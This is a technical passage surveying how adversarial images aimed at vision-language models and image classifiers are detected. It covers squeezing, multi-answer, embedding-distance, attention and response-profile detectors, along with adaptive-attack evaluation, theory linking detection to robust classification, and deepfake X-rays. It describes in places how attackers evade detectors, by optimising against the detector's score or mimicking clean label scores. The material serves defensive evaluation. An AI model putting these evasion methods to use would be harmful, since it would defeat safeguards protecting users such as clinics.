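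Comparing the two outputs is safer than squeezing every picture and trusting the result. Xu and colleagues give the example of a picture whose pixels are all just above or just below middle grey. People see plain grey, but rounding the pixels to pure black and white can turn it into any image the attacker likes. The comparison would catch this because the model would give very different outputs for the two versions. They measured detection rates against attackers who didn't know about the squeezers, and left attackers who did for future work. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes a later variant by Liang and colleagues, which sets the filtering strength according to how much detail the picture contains and flags the picture if its label changes.

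Open-ended answers have no fixed list of labels to compare, so VALD, the defence by Kadvil and colleagues, looks for disagreement first between image vectors and then between written descriptions. It has four stages:

1. The software makes ten changed copies of the picture by cropping, masking some pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. The model's vision encoder turns them all into vectors in one batch. If the copies' vectors are on average similar enough to the original's, the picture passes and the model answers as usual.
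2. Otherwise, the VLM describes the original and all ten copies separately.
3. A small text model turns the eleven descriptions into vectors and measures how far they diverge. If they agree closely enough, the original answer stands.
4. If not, a larger language model reads the descriptions, without the picture, and writes one that keeps what most of them share.

In one example, the VLM described an altered picture as a coconut beauty product, but it described most of the changed copies as a snow-covered park with a wooden bench. The final description kept the park and the bench but left out a bird and a green object that appeared in the descriptions of only a few copies.

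Using several kinds of change matters because an attacker may have prepared for one of them. M-Attack, for example, uses cropping while it builds a picture. When Kadvil's team used only crops against it, the repaired descriptions were no closer to the truth than with no defence, scoring 0.359 against 0.360. Blur alone raised the score to 0.707, close to the 0.722 for undefended clean pictures. The mixture scored 0.673, lower than blur alone, but it doesn't require the operator to guess the attack.

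The tests used three small open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B. VALD flagged between 91.2% and 99.9% of altered pictures, and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. The altered pictures it missed were mostly failed attacks that had barely changed the description. Describing a picture took 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 seconds if the first stage cleared the picture, and 22.9 seconds if it went through all four stages. In a stream where 95% of pictures were clean, the average was 3.8 seconds, and only about 57% of the alarms were correct. A false alarm mostly just delays the user, who still gets a description.

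The right threshold for VALD depends on the kind of picture, and a threshold set on one photograph collection led it to flag more clean pictures from another. VALD also relies on errors varying from copy to copy, but some recur. Given copies of a noisy picture of two motorcycles, the VLM reported a third motorcycle for most of them, and the final description included all three. The strongest transfer attacks pose a similar problem. JPEG compression barely weakened the attack by Jia's group, so a detector that compared answers before and after compression would often have found the same wrong answer twice.

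### Distance from ordinary pictures

Another approach is to ask whether the picture's vector lies where the vectors of ordinary pictures lie. A nearest-neighbour detector takes a batch of clean pictures and averages the distances from the new picture to, say, the ten closest. Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how widely clean pictures vary in each direction:

distance = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

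Here z is the new picture's vector, μ is the average of the clean vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records their spread. Suppose there are only two directions, and clean vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one and 1 in the other. A picture 5 units from the average is at distance 0.5 if it lies in the wide direction, which is common for clean pictures, but at distance 5 if it lies in the narrow direction, and few clean pictures would be that far out.

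Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, argue that such measures suit vision-language encoders because the vectors of clean pictures vary little in many directions. They found that these vectors concentrate along fewer directions than in an ordinary image classifier, and that perturbations moved pictures in the directions that clean ones hardly use. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an altered picture will on average lie further from a randomly chosen clean picture than the original did. One assumption is that the attack drives vectors as far as possible from the clean distribution. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer might instead aim for the vector of another real photograph. The altered picture might then land among ordinary ones, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

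A picture altered to match a caption may be easier to detect. *GeoDetect* cites evidence that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. The illusions in the previous section matched their target labels far more closely than real photographs match their own. If the encoder in that attack also separates images from texts, a picture that close to a caption is probably outside the region where photographs lie.

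GeoDetect can use any of four measures. Besides the two above, one estimates how densely clean pictures fill the space around the new one, and another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a CLIP model, the nearest-neighbour version had an AUC of at least 99.6% on all five classification datasets. It did far worse on ALBEF, a model that merges image and text vectors in a further network. When the attack targeted the merged vectors, the nearest-neighbour AUC on ImageNet was 51.9%, about the same as guessing, while Mahalanobis distance reached 81.4%. The likely reason is that both measures are computed from the image encoder's output, which such an attack need not change much. On TCL, a model of the same type, the nearest-neighbour AUC for one image-search task was 32.9%, which means that altered pictures usually scored as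 more ordinary than clean ones.

The team then let the attacker include the detector's score in the optimisation. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour AUC fell from 100% to 61.2% for one CLIP model and from 99.8% to 51.4% for ALBEF. LID did better on another collection, COCO, with AUCs between 83.8% and 94.7%, but for one CLIP model on Flickr30k it fell from 99.4% to 31.6%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains effective under such attacks. That is fair for LID on COCO, but the nearest-neighbour result for ALBEF on Flickr30k is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

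### Attention under an irrelevant question

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, noticed that when they asked a VLM yes/no questions about clean photographs, its attention to the image tokens followed much the same pattern from one photograph to the next. The pattern was different for altered photographs. They used this difference to build a detector, which runs the model on every picture with the question "Is there a clock?", whatever the user wants to know. The detector uses only the attention from the first generated word to each image token, not the answer itself.

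The main test model, InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model, has 32 layers and receives 32 image tokens. At each layer, several attention heads compute separate attention values, and the detector keeps the highest for each token. That gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per picture. The team trained a linear classifier on these numbers to separate 5,000 clean pictures from 5,000 altered versions. A small decision tree that used only two of the numbers was right 87.6% of the time.

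In a test with equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, the full classifier caught 96.5% of those altered with the attack used in training and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean ones. With attacks on the vision encoder, which were not used in training, it caught all the altered pictures but flagged 10% of the clean ones, so with ten clean pictures for every altered one, half of its alarms were false. The unfamiliar attack, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the extra false alarms, can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed classifier's false alarms depend only on the clean pictures. The two tests must have differed in some other way too.

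They address this by asking two more questions, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", and flagging a picture only if at least two of the three questions raise an alarm. This cut the false positives in that test to about 1% without missing any altered pictures. Only pictures that fail the clock question need the extra questions.

Very faint changes are harder to catch. The classifier, trained on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, caught about 83% of pictures with changes of up to 4/255 but only about 40% at 2/255. The method did better on pictures that earlier researchers had made using other models and that had fooled commercial systems of the time. Detectors for four versions of InstructBLIP caught 98% to 100% of them. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the clock question. The method also needs access to the model's attention and a separately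 trained classifier for each model.

### A detector worked through

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) combines several of these signals in a detector for CLIP-style models. An attacker who alters a picture of a ship so that the model labels it "truck" has checked the picture's similarity to the classifier's labels, but probably not to unrelated phrases about food or plants.

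The detector uses 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. The encoder turns the picture into a vector, and the software computes its similarity to each prompt. It then summarises the 70 similarities as 43 numbers, called features:

| What the features measure | How many |
|---|---|
| Total of the positive similarities, average, spread and maximum for each of the seven categories | 28 |
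| How evenly the totals are spread over the categories, and the gap between the top two | 2 |
| How much related prompts disagree, overall and locally | 5 |
| How the similarities change when the software blends each with those of related prompts | 3 |
| How unusual the similarities are within the top two categories | 2 |
| How much the picture's vector and similarities change after a slight alteration | 2 |
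| Length of the picture's vector | 1 |

For the third row, the software links each prompt to the prompts with the most similar text vectors. The overall disagreement is a sum over these links:

disagreement = sum of (link strength) × (similarity to one prompt − similarity to the other)²

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to a prompt about cars and 0.24 to one about trucks. With a link strength of 1, this pair adds 0.0001. If an attack raises only the car similarity, to 0.34, the pair adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. The local features record whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few prompts or spread over many. The fourth row tests the same idea by repeatedly replacing each similarity with 85% of itself plus 15% of its neighbours' average. If related prompts already agree, the similarities change little.

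The features in the fifth row are squared Mahalanobis distances, computed on similarities instead of image vectors. Those in the sixth come from three extra copies of the image with small shifts, mild blur or a change of contrast, a method close to feature squeezing. The last feature may contribute nothing, because the paper's formulas scale the image's vector to length 1 before measuring its length.

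For one CIFAR-10 picture, the evenness feature, which is an entropy, was 1.923. The maximum for seven categories is about 1.946, so the picture's similarity was spread almost evenly over animals, vehicles, food and the other categories. The top two categories differed by only about 1.2 percentage points. The category totals alone are a poor guide to what is in such a picture, which helps explain why the detector needs finer measurements.

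Finally, the software rescales each of the 43 features using its average and spread on clean training pictures, then feeds them all into a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The network has about 52,000 weights and outputs a single suspicion score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it on clean and altered pictures and leave the CLIP-style model unchanged.

#### Results

The standard tests used a separate detector for each attack. With the ViT-B/16 encoder on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.9% for PGD, which takes repeated small steps from a random start, 99.6% for CW, and 99.9% for Flow, which warps the picture slightly instead of changing its brightness. Detectors trained only on PGD and tested on four other attacks had AUCs from 90% to 98% on CIFAR-10 across three encoders. With ViT-B/16, the lowest was 90.4%, for CW, so some of the near-perfect standard result came from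 training the detector on the same attack used to test it.

At a threshold that flags 5% of clean pictures, the full detector caught 92.85% of PGD pictures. The 28 category features and the two in the second row caught 74.1% on their own. Adding the two features from slightly altered copies raised this to 88.25%, the largest gain from any single addition. These two features also account for most of the running time. The full detector takes about 29 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 6 for a plain confidence check, because the encoder has to process four versions of each picture. Using only the original picture takes about 13 milliseconds, but a version without the altered-copy features caught 86.55%, about six percentage points less than the full detector.

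The response profile had a higher AUC than plain confidence in 39 of the 45 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack in the standard tests. Confidence did better in the other six, all on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its largest lead was for CW with one encoder, where it reached 99.5% and the response profile 91.7%. One possible reason is that ordinary pictures get low confidence when so many labels compete, while an attack that pushes an image well past the decision boundary gets unusually high confidence. High confidence would then indicate an attack, whereas low confidence is the usual warning sign. Confidence was inconsistent, though, and its AUC fell to 58.3% for CW with the same encoder on STL-10, another small-image dataset.

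All these attackers ignored the detector. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the attack also tried to evade it:

| Detector | PGD | CW | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 82.4% | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.5% | 70.8% | 63.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.1% | 69.9% | 64.0% |
| Density | 72.8% | 68.7% | 65.1% |
| LID | 68.4% | 66.8% | 61.7% |

The values are AUCs. The response profile ranked first throughout, and it may be harder to evade because the attacker has to keep many measurements normal at once. Its AUCs were still 16 to 23 percentage points below the standard results, though the comparison is approximate because this test used a closely related version of the encoder and a separate protocol. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the evasion step only briefly, so it is hard to judge how much further a more determined attacker could lower the AUCs.

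The tests also differ greatly from a VLM reading an X-ray. A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 × 32 pixels, smaller than the 56 × 56 area that a single Gemma 3 image token covers. The model chooses from a fixed list of labels instead of answering a question in its own words. These results don't show how well 70 prompts about animals, vehicles and food would separate altered X-rays from genuine ones.

### Choosing a signal

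The choice depends on the likely attack and on how much of the model the operator can reach.

| Signal | Suits | Access needed | Extra cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Attacks that stop just past the border between labels | Label probabilities | Almost none |
| Feature squeezing | Small, finely tuned changes | Label probabilities | One more run per squeezer |
| Distance in embedding space | Attacks that move the image encoder's output | Encoder, and clean pictures of the same kind | Under 1 millisecond once the encoder has run |
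| Attention (PIP) | Changes of about 4/255 or more | The model's attention, and altered pictures for training | One short question, or three if suspicious |
| Several answers (VALD) | Misleading changes to pictures that a VLM describes freely | Encoder for the quick first stage, answers for the rest | 0.1 seconds if the picture passes, about 21 if it goes through every stage |
| Response profile | Several attack types, including warping | CLIP-style encoder, and altered pictures for training | About 23 milliseconds |

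Someone who runs an open model can combine these methods by running an embedding check on every picture and asking for several descriptions only when the check flags a picture. People who use a commercial model through its company's interface normally can't access its encoder or attention, so they can only compare several answers. VALD's recipe for this requires ten extra requests per picture.

Another option is to screen the picture with an open encoder before sending it to a commercial model. Attackers who target commercial models usually use open encoders to make their pictures, so the side effects may show up in the open encoder. PIP's success with pictures that had fooled commercial systems supports this, but those systems were from 2023, and newer attacks transfer better between models.

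Some of the crafted inputs in the previous section probably evade every signal in the table. A photograph of a clock beside a note reading "taxi" is an ordinary photograph, so its vector may not be unusual, and the word will stay legible after mild blur and compression. None of these detectors checks individual statements, so they can't identify which details the model invented.

A check for pairs of images that become identical when resized would have to start from the full-size file. An operator could shrink that file by two different methods and compare the model's answers, since a pair built to match under one method may not match under another.

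## Judging whether a detector will hold up in use

Most of the detection rates in the previous section come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. They measure only how well a detector picks up the side effects of that kind of search for adversarial pictures. An attacker who also aims for a low suspicion score will produce pictures with different side effects.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that someone builds after the defence is final, using knowledge of how it works. The threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change, is the only restriction on the attack. If the developers later change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and they need a new one.

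### Two rounds of re-testing

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. In the first test, where the attacker didn't know that a detector existed, six of the ten did much worse than their developers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner's own attack (CW) was stronger than the attacks in the original tests. One detector, a second network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of CW images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones.

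They then attacked each detector with full knowledge of it and evaded all ten. To measure what protection remained, they compared how much they had to change a picture with and without the detector. Five detectors made no difference, three made a slight one, and two helped only on simple pictures. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| What the detector used | Pictures | When the attacker ignored it | Change needed to evade it |
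|---|---|---|---|
| A second network that judges the picture | MNIST | Caught 98% | 1.1 times as large |
| A second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Caught 81% | 1.3 times as large |
| A slight blur before classification | MNIST | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No larger |
| Disagreement when parts of the classifier switch off at random | CIFAR-10 | Caught 95% | 5 times as large |

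Even the change in the last row was too faint for people to see. Carlini and Wagner still considered this detector the only one they hadn't completely broken.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the test pictures. One used a statistical difference between clean and altered MNIST digits that came from the pictures' black borders. The border pixels are almost always exactly zero in a clean picture, and the attacks made them slightly brighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Another detector measured how densely clean pictures surround a new one in the network's last hidden layer. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of the altered pictures as more typical than their originals.

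Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. In one test, the attacker knew a detector's design and trained a copy on different images. Images made to evade the copy also evaded the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended model. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, found that evasion carries over mostly between detectors with related architectures, and that high scores on unperturbed images didn't imply robustness to attack.

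Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed against the detector that switched off parts of the network. The detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They found that their objective was poorly suited to their search method, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector held up better against an informed attacker than it does.

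By 2020 the developers of nearly every new defence had tested it with an adaptive attack of their own, and many stopped there. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Several were detectors, and most of the others were classifiers meant to answer correctly under attack. The team got around all thirteen with techniques already in the literature, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

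One detector added random noise to a picture and checked whether the classifier's label scores shifted, an idea close to feature squeezing. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they leave the classifier either barely confident or abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed attacks to match the label scores of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detection rate fell to 17%. When the attacks also accounted for the noise, the rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false-positive rate on clean pictures.

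Another detector kept part of its robustness. It used a separate model for each class to score how well the picture fitted that class, chose the class with the highest score, and rejected the picture if that score was too low. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected their attack on it to fail. Its developers had tested it with an attack that raised the score of a wrong class but did nothing to hold down the score of the correct one, so the attack could raise all the scores together without changing the label. Correcting this cut the share of pictures on which the defence held from 55% to 37%, at 5% false positives. Tramèr and colleagues think 37% is close to the true figure because the design is simple and longer searches lowered it by only about one more percentage point. But training a plain classifier on adversarial pictures gives better robustness.

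An adaptive test therefore gives an upper limit on a detector's robustness, and a weak attack sets that limit too high. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector against informed attackers on STL-10, its average AUC was 83.8%, somewhat better than on CIFAR-10. The results of 2017 and 2020 give little reason to expect either result to hold against an outside team's best attack.

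### What a sound test includes

A sound test attacks the whole system, including the detector and any step that blurs or resizes the picture. A higher value of the attack's objective should also always mean a more successful attack. Several of the 2020 failures came from objectives that an attack could satisfy without fooling anything, and complicated objectives were a common cause. One detector's developers had combined four goals in their attack, and a simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without ever triggering the detector.

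Gradient masking can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Some designs make the pixel calculation useless to an attacker without removing the model's weaknesses. One of the thirteen defences did this on purpose, and its developers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a useful direction for the attack by averaging the calculation over many slightly different pictures, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Tests should therefore include attacks that don't depend on this calculation.

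Readers can often spot a weak attack from the published numbers. An attacker who knows about the detector should do clearly better than one who doesn't, so similar results for both suggest that the informed attack is badly designed. Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing when the allowed change is very large. One of the thirteen defences had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when every pixel could move by half the full brightness range. A change that large can turn every picture into the same plain grey, which no model can classify.

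When a paper tests several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the best attack for each picture. Suppose one attack fools the system on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that a credible test checks whether every altered picture stays within the stated limits and reports how often the attacks succeeded, so that the detector gets no credit for attacks that would have failed anyway.

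No standard software can replace this work. AutoAttack, a well-known automated set of attacks, was tested on four of the defences from the 2020 study. It only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Such tools also can't be run directly on many detectors.

### What a detection claim implies about classification

Re-testing each defence takes days or weeks of expert work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a check that needs only the figures in a defence's own paper. It proves that a robust detector could be used to build a robust classifier.

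Let f be a classifier that either gives a picture a label or rejects it. Call f robust on a picture x at distance d if it meets two conditions:

- It labels x itself correctly.
- For every picture within distance d of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects.

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. We can build a second classifier, g, that never rejects. Given a picture z, g runs f and returns f's label if f accepts z. If f rejects z, g searches all pictures within d/2 of z for one that f accepts and returns f's label for that picture.

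Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most d/2 to produce z. The search can't come back empty, because x lies within d/2 of z and f accepts x. It may find some other picture, w, first. In that case:

distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ d/2 + d/2 = d

So w lies within d of x. Since f is robust on x and accepted w, the label it gave w is correct. The same holds for z's label if f accepted z straight away. Therefore g correctly labels every picture within d/2 of x. Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

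The conversion applies to each picture separately, so a detector that is robust on 90% of pictures at 8/255 yields a classifier that is at least 90% accurate under attack at 4/255. In 2021 the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached about 79% at 4/255. A claim to have built such a detector therefore implies a large advance in classification.

Papers seldom report robustness in this form, so Tramèr uses a lower limit:

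robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − false-negative rate − ordinary error rate

The false-negative rate is the share of altered pictures that the detector misses. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, a false-negative rate of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%, which together imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half the distance. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. He applied this check to fourteen detectors, and twelve implied a classifier better than any that existed. One of the twelve, feature squeezing, implied 67% on ImageNet, where the best comparable classifier reached 54%. Its figures come from attackers who didn't know about the detector, and the gap is probably there because those figures don't hold for all attacks.

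A detector can pass this check and still be useless. The noise-based detector that dropped to 0% in 2020 was one of the two that passed, because its figures implied 66%, below the 79% that classifiers reached. The check also depends on current baselines, so applying it now means looking up how well today's robust classifiers do.

#### What the proof leaves open

The search inside g may be infeasible, because for a neural network it is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably. A bold detection claim could therefore be true without anyone being able to build the classifier it implies. Tramèr replies that the claim would still be surprising, because researchers know of no way to turn extra computation into robustness, and data seems to be the scarcer resource. Classifiers trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures can already withstand attacks on all of their training pictures,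 but extending this to new pictures is difficult. This evidence comes from current methods and could change.

Results for certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a given distance can succeed, fit the theory closely. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at 8/255.

The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made in succession can't move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. Measuring a change by the area of a connected patch of pixels doesn't satisfy this condition, so the proof doesn't cover stickers. It also doesn't cover a handwritten note reading "taxi", unless d is so large that the result is of no practical interest.

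For a VLM that answers in free text, the derivation above still seems to work if one can say which answers count as correct. Tramèr's converse result, that a robust classifier yields a robust detector, is harder to carry over. That detector rejects a picture if any neighbour within d/2 gets a different label. Suppose it accepts an altered picture z within d of the original x. The picture halfway between them is within d/2 of both, so it has the same label as z, and the robust classifier labels it correctly. The label of z is therefore correct too. With free text, however, two neighbours can get different answers that are both right, so the detector would reject a picture described as "a ship" because a neighbour was described as "a large boat". *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) notes in a related proof that disagreement reveals an error in classification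 but not in generative tasks.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses the reduction constructively, combining rejection with a method that learns from the unlabelled pictures it has to judge. In theory, the combination needs less training data. The theoretical version is too slow to run, but it led to a practical algorithm.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports large gains from adding a detector to classifiers already trained to resist attacks. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, one classifier labeled 55.88% of pictures correctly. With the detector, the system either labeled the picture correctly or raised an alarm in 83.08% of cases. Tramèr's theory predicts some gain, because the system only has to match a classifier attacked at half the distance. The paper makes a much bolder claim for another classifier, which went from 6.84% to 77.44%. The detector supplied nearly all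 of the robustness in that case, so the figure depends almost entirely on how good the attack on the detector was.

### Robust encoders

If robust classification and detection are so closely linked, making the underlying model more robust should also help a detector. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers craft adversarial images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Tramèr calls it the only defence without a proof of robustness that had held up over time as of 2021.

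*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) found that adversarial training increased the margin by which the correct label outscored the others on clean pictures. The same detector then caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Training on pictures with random noise also helped.

Adversarial training may also protect the noise-based detector from the attack that defeated it. That attack made an altered picture's label scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class. Tramèr and colleagues note that such matching is hard to achieve on adversarially trained models. They suspect the attack would fail on such a model, but left the question open.

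In a VLM, the vision encoder is the natural place to apply adversarial training, since most of the attacks on commercial models work by moving the encoder's vectors. A robust encoder's vectors would move less for the same change in pixels, so the attacker would have to make a larger and perhaps more visible change. However, the evidence above comes from image classifiers, and it doesn't show how much robustness would carry over to a model that writes open-ended answers. Adding a defence to a robust model doesn't always help, either. Tramèr and colleagues found several combinations less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the developers had trained them against attacks too weak to find the worst pictures.

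### When almost every picture is genuine

A detector that withstands every attack can still be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a clinic processes 10,000 X-rays, of which 10 are altered, and its detector performs as well as the response-profile detector did on its best-documented test, with 92.85% true positives at 5% false positives. It catches 10 × 0.9285 ≈ 9 of the altered X-rays. It also flags 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 genuine ones. Of about 509 alarms, 9 are right, or 1.8%. In general:

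share of alarms that are right = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of inputs that are altered, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If half the X-rays were altered, as in many published tests, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The clinic can use a stricter threshold or send flagged X-rays to a second detector. The next table shows what each option might achieve. The true-positive rates at stricter thresholds and the second detector's rates of 90% and 5% are invented for illustration.

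| Arrangement | Altered X-rays caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 5% false positives | 9.3 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Stricter: 1% false positives, 80% true positives | 8.0 | 100 | 7.4% |
| Stricter still: 0.1% false positives, 60% true positives | 6.0 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Second detector with unrelated errors | 8.4 | 25 | 25% |
| Second detector that repeats 40% of the false alarms | 8.4 | 200 | 4.0% |

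The clinic would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half the alarms to be right, assuming the detector kept its true-positive rate of 92.85%. A few hundred clean pictures are too few to establish such a low rate. Even a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean pictures could plausibly have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 false alarms at the clinic.

A second detector helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. Both may wrongly flag an overexposed X-ray. Misses can coincide too. In the test with the stronger classifier, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* missed about 27% of all altered pictures, but the paper's figures imply that it missed about 38% of those that fooled the classifier, which are the ones that matter. An attacker who knows about both detectors can also target both.

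How the stages are combined also matters. The clinic above raises an alarm only if both detectors flag the input, but one of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner re-tested rejected a picture if any of its stages flagged it. On MNIST, its first stage alone rejected 37% of clean digits, and the full sequence rejected 92%. On CIFAR-10, the full sequence rejected 98% of clean pictures.

A false alarm may do little harm if it only triggers a slower check, as in VALD, but it can do serious harm if it delays a diagnosis. The clinic's risk from missed attacks depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. If an attacker can submit ten different altered X-rays, each with an independent 7.15% chance of going undetected, the chance that the detector misses at least one is about 52%. Limiting repeated submissions may then protect the clinic more than raising the detector's AUC by a few points.

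### Questions to put to a detection paper

- Did the attacker know about the detector and try to fool it and the model together? If not, the results apply only to attackers who are unaware of it.
- Did the informed attacker do clearly better than the uninformed one? Similar results usually mean that the informed attack was weak.
- How often did the attacks fool the model with the detector switched off? A detector shouldn't get credit for attacks that had already failed.
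- Did a picture have to survive every attack in the test to count as safe?
- What is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, the minimum that Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, and how many clean pictures is it based on?
- What classifier would the claim imply at half the distance, and does anything that good exist?
- Do the clean test pictures resemble the ones in use, including their borders, compression and source?
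- Which attacks fall outside the threat model? For a VLM these often include written words, stickers and details that resizing removes.
- How common are altered inputs where the detector will run, and what happens to a picture after an alarm?
- Has an outside team attacked it, and can others obtain the code? In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors themselves because their developers hadn't released the code.

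## Checking where an input came from

All the detectors described so far look for traces of alteration. A synthetic X-ray filed as a patient's scan may contain none, because a generator made the whole picture, and a VLM may still describe it correctly. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* treats such images as a problem of authenticity, separate from errors of interpretation. A clinic can look for statistical differences between synthetic and genuine pictures, or for evidence outside the picture.

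### A limit on what the picture can reveal

Suppose synthetic X-rays tend to show smoother bones than genuine ones, and a clinic sorts its pictures by smoothness (the shares are invented):

| | Rough | Medium | Smooth | Very smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Synthetic | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A detector that flags the two smoother groups catches 50% of the synthetic X-rays and wrongly flags 30% of the genuine ones. No other choice of groups gives a gap wider than these 20 percentage points. Statisticians call the widest possible gap the total variation distance, or TV. If P(A) is the probability that a genuine picture falls in some set A, and Q(A) is the same probability for a synthetic one, then:

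TV = the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A

TV is 0 if the two kinds of picture are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with a fixed threshold amounts to a choice of A, since it raises an alarm for some pictures and not for others. Its true-positive rate is Q(A) and its false-positive rate is P(A), so:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

This holds at every threshold. At a false-positive rate of x, the true-positive rate can't exceed x + TV, and it can't exceed 1 either. The AUC is therefore at most the area under a line that rises from TV to 1 and then stays flat. The rising part covers an area of (1 − TV)²/2 + TV × (1 − TV), and the flat part adds TV. The sum simplifies to:

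AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 68%. The smoothness detector reaches 62.5%, counting ties as half.

Sharpening the picture or passing it through a larger network can't raise the limit, though it can help a poor detector get closer to it. Suppose software turns picture x into T(x), and a detector flags x whenever T(x) falls in some set B. This is already a rule for flagging x, so the definition of TV covers it. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a randomised detector is an average of fixed ones and can't beat the best of them.

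Nobody can calculate TV for real and synthetic X-rays, because nobody can write down either distribution. But any detector's results give a lower estimate, since TV is at least as large as the gap the detector achieves. The limit applies to one picture at a time. If someone files 100 independent X-rays that are either all genuine or all synthetic, small differences accumulate, and a TV of 0.2 per picture becomes at least 0.87 for the batch. An insurer might therefore catch someone who submits many fakes but miss someone who submits only one.

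Sometimes the picture contains no evidence of the forgery. If a forger files one patient's genuine scan under another patient's name, the picture comes from the same distribution as every other genuine scan. Without other information about the patient, the total variation distance (TV) between correctly filed and misfiled scans is 0.

### How well people and models spot synthetic X-rays

*The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman et al., 2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries on two sets of X-rays, 264 in total. The first set contained 77 genuine X-rays of various body parts and 77 that GPT-4o generated. The second contained 55 genuine chest X-rays and 55 from RoentGen, an open generator built for chest X-rays.

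The radiologists first assessed the quality of one set of X-rays and gave diagnoses without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, according to the RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. The release reports that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", and The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, a Reuters story, uses nearly the same words. The 41% is a share of the radiologists, though this wording could be read as the share of fakes they caught. The study's abstract states more clearly that seven of the 17 radiologists noticed that the set contained AI-generated X-rays. The figure doesn't show how many fakes those seven could have pointed out, and the other ten were not looking for any.

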